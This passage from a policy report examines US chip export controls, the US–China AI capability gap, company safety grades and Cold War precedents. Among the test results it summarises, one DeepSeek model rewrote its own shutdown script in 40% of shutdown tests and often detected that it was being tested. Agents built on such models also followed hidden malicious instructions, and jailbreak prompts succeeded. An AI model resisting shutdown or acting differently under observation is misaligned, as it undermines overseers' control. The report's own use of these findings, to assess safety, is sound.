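These add up to about 3.8 million, of which smuggled and rented chips make up 44%. Grunewald similarly concludes that they are almost half of China's AI computing power. The total leaves out smuggling in 2026 and the output of Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors. So the gap would have been much larger if the controls had been enforced as written, and the November rule puts about a quarter of the total at risk.

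### How far Chinese models trail

Testers measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months by finding the first American model that scored as high as a given Chinese one and counting the time between their releases. The gap in months is more informative than the difference in scores, which shrinks as both models approach the top of a test.

The gap looked very small in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. OpenAI had shown o1, the first well-known model of this kind, four months earlier. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, with about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, and estimated that the final training run cost less than $6 million. Many people concluded that the chip controls had failed.

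R1 was weaker evidence for this than it seemed. The H800 did arithmetic at nearly the speed of the H100, and Nvidia could sell it to China until October 2023. DeepSeek had shown what a talented team could do with good American chips, but that was little evidence of what it could do without them. The $6 million figure also excluded the experiments before the final run, which usually cost much more than the run itself.

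Later measurements show that the gap did not steadily close after R1. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. *US vs China*, an anonymous web page, quotes the Stanford AI Index 2026 as giving the best American model a lead of 2.7 percentage points. The previous year's index had put the gap at about two percent, so the rapid narrowing that Abiri described appears to have stopped.

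These tests may understate the American lead, because they compare publicly available models and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones. The lead also varies by task. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the American lead was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, the skills most relevant for using AI to help build the next model.

Developers that are behind can narrow the gap by training their models on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing this with Claude. It says DeepSeek collected about 150,000 exchanges and Moonshot more than three million. The method works only with models that the follower can use, so a leader keeps more of its lead if it keeps its best model private.

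Published weights help followers more directly, because they can start from the whole model. The best open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese, so a Chinese company that falls behind can build on a rival's model. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that outside developers' best adaptations of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. It also found that Chinese developers used American open models extensively.

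### The gap between American companies

The leading American companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, available only to selected users, took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then took first place. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second a week later, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, came third.

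When the lead changes within two weeks, no developer has much time for caution. If Anthropic paused for three months, the leading Chinese developers would probably still be behind it, but Google and OpenAI would not. In the 2013 race model, slowing a Chinese developer in this situation does little for the leader's safety, unless the rivalry with China is much more hostile than the rivalry among American developers.

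### What the gap would have been without controls

The export controls may not have caused the American lead of seven or eight months. American companies were already ahead before the controls began in October 2022, and they have more money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They could not have matched American spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any of its chips.

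IFP, another Washington think tank, calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and none were smuggled. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's B300, the advantage would be less than fourfold. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) compares single chips and finds that the recent loosening of the rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to about 3.5-fold.

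Rhodium Group looks further ahead, at two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers. In the other, it stops smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
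|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, the American lead in computing power depends about as much on Chinese chip production as on American policy. The lead is fivefold under strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production, the same as under relaxed rules with slow growth. So if strict controls caused the fast growth, and relaxed ones would have prevented it, the strict controls would not make the American lead any larger in 2030, though they would have made it larger in the years before.

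Converting a lead in computing power into months of progress is harder. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of another's computing power is about two years behind it in computing power. But Chinese models trail American ones by only seven or eight months. The difference probably reflects copying, published research and the large share of American chips used to serve customers rather than to improve models.

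If that relation held, doubling the chip gap would set China back another nine months in computing power but perhaps only three in models. Rhodium Group thinks strict enforcement would double the gap by 2027. The three-month estimate is crude because nobody knows whether the relation is stable, but it suggests that enforcement alone would not easily produce the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic has hoped for. Much of the increase in the lead would have to come from preventing the copying of models.

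### Did scarcity hold China back or push it forward?

Chinese developers have often said they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. He said serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a lot of its computing power to research. Both men had a reason to complain, since they wanted to buy more chips, but companies trying to attract investors don't usually exaggerate their weaknesses.

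DeepSeek's experience with Huawei supports them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had returned to Nvidia's for training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but it is unclear whether it used them for the compute-intensive first stage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that software for Chinese chips is another obstacle because it is unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

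Those who think the controls backfire point to what China has built in response. According to Rhodium Group, Huang believes that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American chips. Castellano (2026) argues in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that the controls give Huawei and its competitor Cambricon a protected home market, with the steady customers that subsidies could not provide. He cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion. These were not orders, and their average price of under $12,000 suggests that many of the cards were much weaker than a B200.

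A protected market helps Huawei only to the extent that it can make chips to sell. It already has more demand than it can meet, and it is short of memory and good manufacturing, which more customers would not immediately fix. Beijing had made technological self-reliance a national priority in its five-year plans well before October 2022. The controls surely made that policy more urgent, but China would have pursued it anyway.

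The effect on research is better documented. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied public software projects for language models to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese-linked projects each gained 0.143 extra copies a week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models.

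The differences are small in absolute terms, about one more copy per project every eight weeks, and copying a project takes only a click. Chinese open-source AI was also growing quickly for other reasons, so the association found in the study can't establish that the controls caused the change. Even if they did, efficient methods do not necessarily close the gap, because Chinese companies publish many of them and an American company with seven times the chips can use them too.

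On balance, the evidence suggests that the controls have so far held China back more than they have helped it. The argument that they will backfire is mostly about the 2030s, when Chinese factories might supply the chips that American ones no longer do.

### What a lead of some months is worth

In November 2026 METR reported that the length of software task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. If Chinese models follow the same path seven months later, they can now do tasks of about seven hours. When the doubling time was seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, the same lag meant only a twofold difference.

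A lead of a given number of months is therefore a larger advantage than it used to be, but it provides no more time for safety work. A company that waits three months also gives up more progress, now forgoing a 1.8-fold increase in the length of task its AI can do, compared with a 1.3-fold increase at the older pace.

A seven-month lead over China would allow for two of the 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require, with about a month left over, as long as Chinese developers did not speed up in the meantime. But no American company leads its American rivals by even 90 days, so the law would have to make all of them wait at the same time.

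## How careful developers are, and what competition has done to their safety decisions

A lead over China makes AI safer only if the American developers who hold it are more careful than the Chinese developers behind them and stay careful while competing with one another. Outsiders can compare what companies publish, test the models they release and check whether they keep their promises, but they learn much less about what a company does with a model before releasing it.

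### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. The overall score averages those grades, with an A worth 4, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0. The table leaves out two of the six areas, governance and information sharing.

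| Company | Country | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | C- | F |
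| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F |

The five American companies score about 1.8 on average, and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. The gap among the American companies is wider, with Anthropic two points above Elon Musk's xAI. The reviewers also scored xAI slightly below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba. American chip controls restrict those two companies but not xAI.

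All three Chinese companies fail risk assessment, and none gets better than a D- for its safety framework. Grades in both areas depend heavily on what a company has published, and none of the three had published a framework setting out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it would do if it found them. They do better on current harms, where grades rely more on benchmarks run by outsiders and on known incidents, and Z.ai and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI. Part of the gap between the countries is therefore probably due to differences in how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it cannot check what companies say about themselves. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer its survey.

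No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best overall scores, as "racing towards recursive self-improvement". The grades measure a company's practices, not the danger it poses. A fairly careful company that is close to building AGI could be more dangerous than a careless one that is years away. A score three times as high also doesn't mean a third of the risk, so the scores can't replace the 10% and 40% in the earlier invented example.

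### What tests of Chinese models have found

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by the day of release. The companies may have run other tests privately, and many of the 857 models are presumably too weak to do much harm.

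In September 2025 CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, tested how easily an attacker could hijack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, repeats this result. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

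These are large differences, but they concern misuse by outsiders. A company that is bad at stopping hijackers could still keep its own AI under control, though it would be unwise to assume so. The American tests are also few and late. According to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each weeks or months after the model's release.

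In a more recent and more detailed test, Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, examined a newer version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. DeepSeek paid for the test but had no say over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor from April, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best models in all five areas tested (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control). Its safety had improved substantially since April, but attackers who adapted their methods to the model still reduced its safety scores by 40 to 65 points out of 100.

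In one test, Concordia AI gave the model a chance to interfere with its own shutdown. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases, or 12% with additional guardrails. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run them without the guardrails. However, Concordia AI often found signs that the model had detected that it was being tested, especially in shutdown tests, so neither percentage reliably predicts its behavior in real use.

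DeepSeek paid for the assessment and let Concordia AI publish unflattering results, which is evidence of some care, but it did so too late to count in the July index. Other Chinese companies have taken similar steps. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that Moonshot had curbed the use of Kimi for cyberattacks and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

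Chinese research on frontier AI safety is also growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, though, so the increase does not show that any developer has changed how it trains its models.

Outsiders can struggle to tell which Chinese developers are careless. CAICT, a think tank attached to the Chinese government, tested coding models in 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, AI Safety in China reported. But CAICT conceals which company's model got which result in most of its published tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Chinese regulators may still know which developers are careless.

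Chip controls may make Chinese developers less careful. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a report from an AI conference in Shanghai, observes that the shortage of computing power also limits safety evaluation. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* allowed for this possibility, since each developer in its model must divide its compute between performance and safety. A thorough test of a large model can require thousands of long runs, and a company that barely has enough compute to serve its customers will be tempted to skip some of them.

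### Binding rules in China and the United States

China has had binding rules on generative AI for longer than the United States. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many public AI services before launch. They must also label AI-generated content and report serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Chinese companies for practices that these rules require. In the 2026 edition, the institute said that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected Chinese regulation, not their own leadership. It described their reliance on government guidance as a strategy of "complete passivity" for highly advanced AI.

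Much of this regulation concerns other kinds of safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the Communist Party also uses it for political stability. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central to its AI policy, and that parts of its idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. A developer may therefore work hard to stop its chatbot from criticising the government and have little time left to test whether it resists shutdown.

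Chinese regulators also listen to industry. They dropped hard-to-meet requirements from a rule on AI companions but strengthened its protections for children, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. AI Safety in China also noted that a recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal duties. The government has started to discuss loss of control more openly, and its AI regulator flagged the risk in September 2026. But in late 2025, CAICT had ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

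US states have done more than Congress to regulate frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. The California law lets each company decide how strict its framework is, so a company can comply even if its framework allows it to relax its safeguards when a competitor does.

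The federal government has mainly relied on voluntary measures, but it can act quickly. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the process as voluntary, contested and incomplete. That month the Commerce Department also ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, citing national security. It used its power over exports, the same kind of law that restricts chip sales to China. The Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

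According to Asia Society, the bodies in both China and the United States that know most about testing AI models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. Neither the Chinese rules nor California's law sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop. Which country's developers would be more careful with AGI therefore depends mostly on the companies' own decisions rather than on the law.

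### Is China racing to AGI?

Part of the argument about carelessness assumes that Chinese developers are racing to build AGI before the Americans. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues report his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

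In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, on technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite both works when they say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 that it is important to take actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". His company would benefit from both, which is a reason to check the claim but does not make it false.

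Beijing's public policy fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's view fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that since early 2025 China had increasingly treated AI as an engine of economic growth, encouraged its use at home and pursued self-sufficiency. According to AI Safety in China, the main themes of an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, were industrial uses, self-reliance and AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". China has also not imposed on AI the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Its companies publish the weights of their best models, which would be strange if Beijing expected those models to bring it a decisive advantage.

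This report defines a race by what developers want, so a company can be racing even if its government is not. The stated aims of DeepSeek and Alibaba suggest that they are. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek exists to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its 2026 index because of the company's sustained investment in research towards superintelligence, even though its models had fallen out of the top ten.

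A secret Chinese state programme is possible but would be difficult to hide. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using almost as much computing power as the whole of China had. A Chinese project as large as OpenAI would have needed almost every AI chip in the country, and the companies that had to give up their chips would have noticed.

Chip scarcity also makes China's behaviour difficult to interpret. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the Chinese focus on other kinds of progress to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. A country that cannot win on scale has good reason to emphasise factory robots and cheap open models, whatever it would prefer. If the shortage is keeping China out of the race, lifting the controls could bring it in. But if Beijing simply has other priorities, the controls aren't needed to prevent a race and might persuade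 it to start one. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits both explanations because the controls were in force the whole time.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

The clearest evidence that competition affects safety is that several developers have reserved the right, in their own policies, to do less on safety if other developers do less.

| Date | Company | What the company may do | When |
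|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosen its restrictions substantially in an emergency | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe is near |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lower the safeguards it requires | Another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Not adopt all of its own protocols | Other organisations do not adopt similar ones |
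| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjust its requirements | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Continue development where it once promised to pause | It does not consider itself the leader, or does not think the risk of catastrophe significant |

Anthropic's 2023 clause is the only one of these that mentions a nation-state. The others apply to any developer, so a careless company in California could trigger them as easily as one in Hangzhou.

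Under its clause, OpenAI would lower its requirements only after confirming that the risks had really changed and announcing the decision, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning behind such clauses is that restraint achieves little once somebody else has released something equally dangerous. This makes sense for misuse, since a criminal who can get instructions from one model gains little from a second. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a second AI that escapes its developer is an additional danger, however reckless the first developer was.

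When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind the company alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic did not name a Chinese competitor in particular. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

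Anthropic's new policy closely resembles the safety case for chip controls, in that the company is more willing to delay if it is ahead. But it would have to be ahead of everyone, and holding China back would not achieve that while OpenAI and Google are so close.

Revenue may have been a motive as well as competition. In 2023 the dangerous capabilities seemed distant, so a promise to stop was easy to make. By 2026 keeping it could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars in revenue. A company that wanted to drop such a promise would look better citing competition than profits, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

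The companies have attached similar conditions to their support for a slowdown. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each meant a pause that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would begin together on terms that outsiders could verify. None of them offered to pause before the others did. In this case the companies did name China as well as their American competitors.

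### Shorter tests and three dismissals

Most reports of hurried testing involve competition between American companies. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had given its safety staff nine days to test GPT-4o, because executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference. A later analysis reportedly found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful.

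In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models. It had spent about six months testing GPT-4, and one person who tested that model said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed the pressure on OpenAI, which was competing with Google, Meta and xAI, to release models quickly. OpenAI said that better and more automated methods had made its tests faster. That could well be true, since much of the work is running thousands of prompts, but automation does not help a tester who needs time to think of a new kind of attack.

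After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This is the best documented case of a Chinese model speeding up an American developer. It supports one part of the argument for chip controls, since a weaker DeepSeek would have given Altman less reason to hurry. Altman did not say whether the earlier releases meant shorter tests.

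Outsiders see even less of how companies use models before release, when the models may already be helping to build their successors. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute how its external tests relate to internal use. It said that external testers had finished only after a period of "broad internal use".

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking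 to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out.

Neither account, as the Associated Press reports it, gives competition as a reason for the dismissals, so the case is poor evidence that racing caused them. It is more relevant to how much outsiders can learn about a company's practices. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies in the index that publish a whistleblowing policy. If employees even there doubt that they can speak freely to evaluators, evaluators may not find out when a company's practices are worse than its published documents.

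### Governments that cite the race

American officials have been more explicit than companies about competition with China. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump presented his own approach as a defence of American leadership in technology. The following month Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

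Abiri calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Companies have encouraged this belief. In its advice to the government in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters had warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China.

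The administration published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan treated China as the main rival and promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers." It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money. It also included safety measures, such as research on how AI systems work internally and how to control them, and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. The plan is evidence that the race weakened the case for regulation in Washington, but not that the government lost all interest in AI's dangers.

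Abiri argues that well-designed rules barely slow companies down and sometimes help them by making their obligations clear. Much of the research behind this comes from environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. But if Abiri is right, the race is a bad reason to deregulate and is less dangerous than the mathematical models suggest. In those models, developers cut safety because doing so makes them faster, but a rival would gain no speed by ignoring a rule that doesn't slow developers down.

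In September 2026, Amodei and other leaders of American AI companies renewed their calls for slower frontier development. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Before meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called them a Cold War playbook. At the meeting, the two governments agreed to keep talking but not to slow down, and Trump said afterward that he still intended to outpace China.

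Trump's answer is strong evidence against the hope that a country with a lead will be more cautious. He believed the United States was ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "We are leading China, and all others". The chip controls were in force, though he had loosened them, and several of the companies that would have had to slow down were asking for a slowdown. He still treated the lead as something to extend. A future president might decide differently, perhaps after a frightening accident, but the controls have not led Trump to conclude that the United States has time to slow down.

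Beijing's answer is harder to interpret. A government that was racing would reject a slowdown, but so might one that suspected the leading country of wanting to preserve its lead.

### When developers have held back

Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 is the best example of caution by a developer with a lead. The model could write programs to exploit the software flaws it found, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with stronger safeguards, to the public in June. No competitor was selling an equally capable model in April, so Anthropic presumably gave up less by waiting than it would have in a closer race.

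However, Anthropic delayed selling the model but did not delay building the next one. The safety case for chip controls depends on the leading developer slowing development, which is a bigger sacrifice because rivals can catch up in the meantime.

Mythos also frightened other people into being more cautious. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credits the model with putting AI safety back on the agenda between Washington and Beijing in May 2026. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their methods secret after separately finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Neither company could be sure it was ahead of the other, but both could see what would happen if criminals learned the details. Shared fear can evidently restrain close competitors, at least when the danger is specific and immediate.

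Developers that are behind sometimes still take precautions that lose them some customers or slow them down, as Z.ai did with its staged release and Moonshot with its limits on cyberattacks. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract, a loss that could benefit a competitor. But a company that resists pressure on one issue can give way on another. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute.

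Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model comes closest to the caution that chip controls should make possible. Chinese developers were seven or eight months behind, so if Anthropic had been worried only about them, it could have waited several times as long and still been ahead.

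## Earlier technology races, Cold War export controls and the US–China talks of 2026

The AI companies that endorsed a pause in 2026 wanted Chinese developers to join it. That would require an agreement between governments, which chip controls could help or hinder. The United States has faced similar choices before. It raced Germany to the atomic bomb, offered to put the bomb under international control, and spent more than forty years keeping Western technology from the Soviet bloc.

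### The race for the atomic bomb

Physicists in America and Britain, many of them refugees from Hitler, urged their governments to work on a bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942, grew to employ more than 100,000 people. In the same year, German officials concluded that a bomb could not be built in time to affect the war, and their physicists continued with a small reactor project. The Allies didn't know this, and for about two years they kept racing to beat Germany to a bomb that it had largely stopped pursuing.

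Fear of Germany changed which risks people would accept. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field in Chicago, because a labour dispute had delayed their planned building outside the city. Arthur Compton, who was in charge, did not ask the university's president for permission because he expected a refusal. The scientists took more care over a danger to everyone. When Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, Hans Bethe and others calculated that it would not. That check took a few people little time, so it is weak evidence that a project in a hurry would accept a delay of months.

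In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project once he learned there was no German bomb to fear. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and strengthening America's position against the Soviet Union. Niels Bohr had proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb early, to make a post-war agreement easier, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea in September 1944.

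The safety case for chip controls depends on the leader in AI slowing down once it learns it is ahead. The Manhattan Project's leaders did not slow down, but they were at war and had reason to finish the weapon whether or not anyone else was building one. AI developers also know far more about their rivals than the Manhattan Project's leaders did, because anyone can test the models that companies release. Stopping was easier in 1944 in one respect, because a single government ran the whole project, whereas several American companies would now have to stop together.

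The Allies also tried to deny their rivals materials. Norwegian commandos and American bombers cut off the Norwegian heavy water that German physicists needed for their reactor. This worked, although the Germans were no longer trying to build a bomb. From 1944 the United States and Britain bought up most of the world's known high-grade uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to make a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Soviet troops had seized about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, miners had found more ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied the design.

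Groves was wrong mainly because uranium was much more common than he believed. A chip embargo should last longer than the uranium one did, because nobody can mine a substitute for ASML's machines. But a stolen AI model could save its thief as much work as Fuchs's information saved the Soviet Union.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. The American report behind his plan had argued that inspection alone would fail, because the same plants could serve power stations or weapons. If the authority ran the plants, it would not have to guess what an owner intended, and a country that seized one would reveal itself at once. Baruch added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of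 a violator. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying all bombs before working out controls. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further because the Soviets could veto it in the Security Council.

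Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the American offer. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the country, so the offer's failure is poor evidence that a more generous one would have worked. But the dispute about who moves first would return in any bargain over chips. Washington would want to inspect Chinese data centres before releasing chips, and Beijing would want the chips, or limits on American companies, before letting inspectors in. A balanced first step should be easier to design in 2026 because both sides have advanced AI, whereas only the United States had the bomb in 1946.

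Denying nuclear technology to allies also had drawbacks. An American law of August 1946 cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own, and Britain tested it in 1952.

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. Its members, eventually Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and each government applied the lists through its own laws. All members had to agree before one could make an exception.

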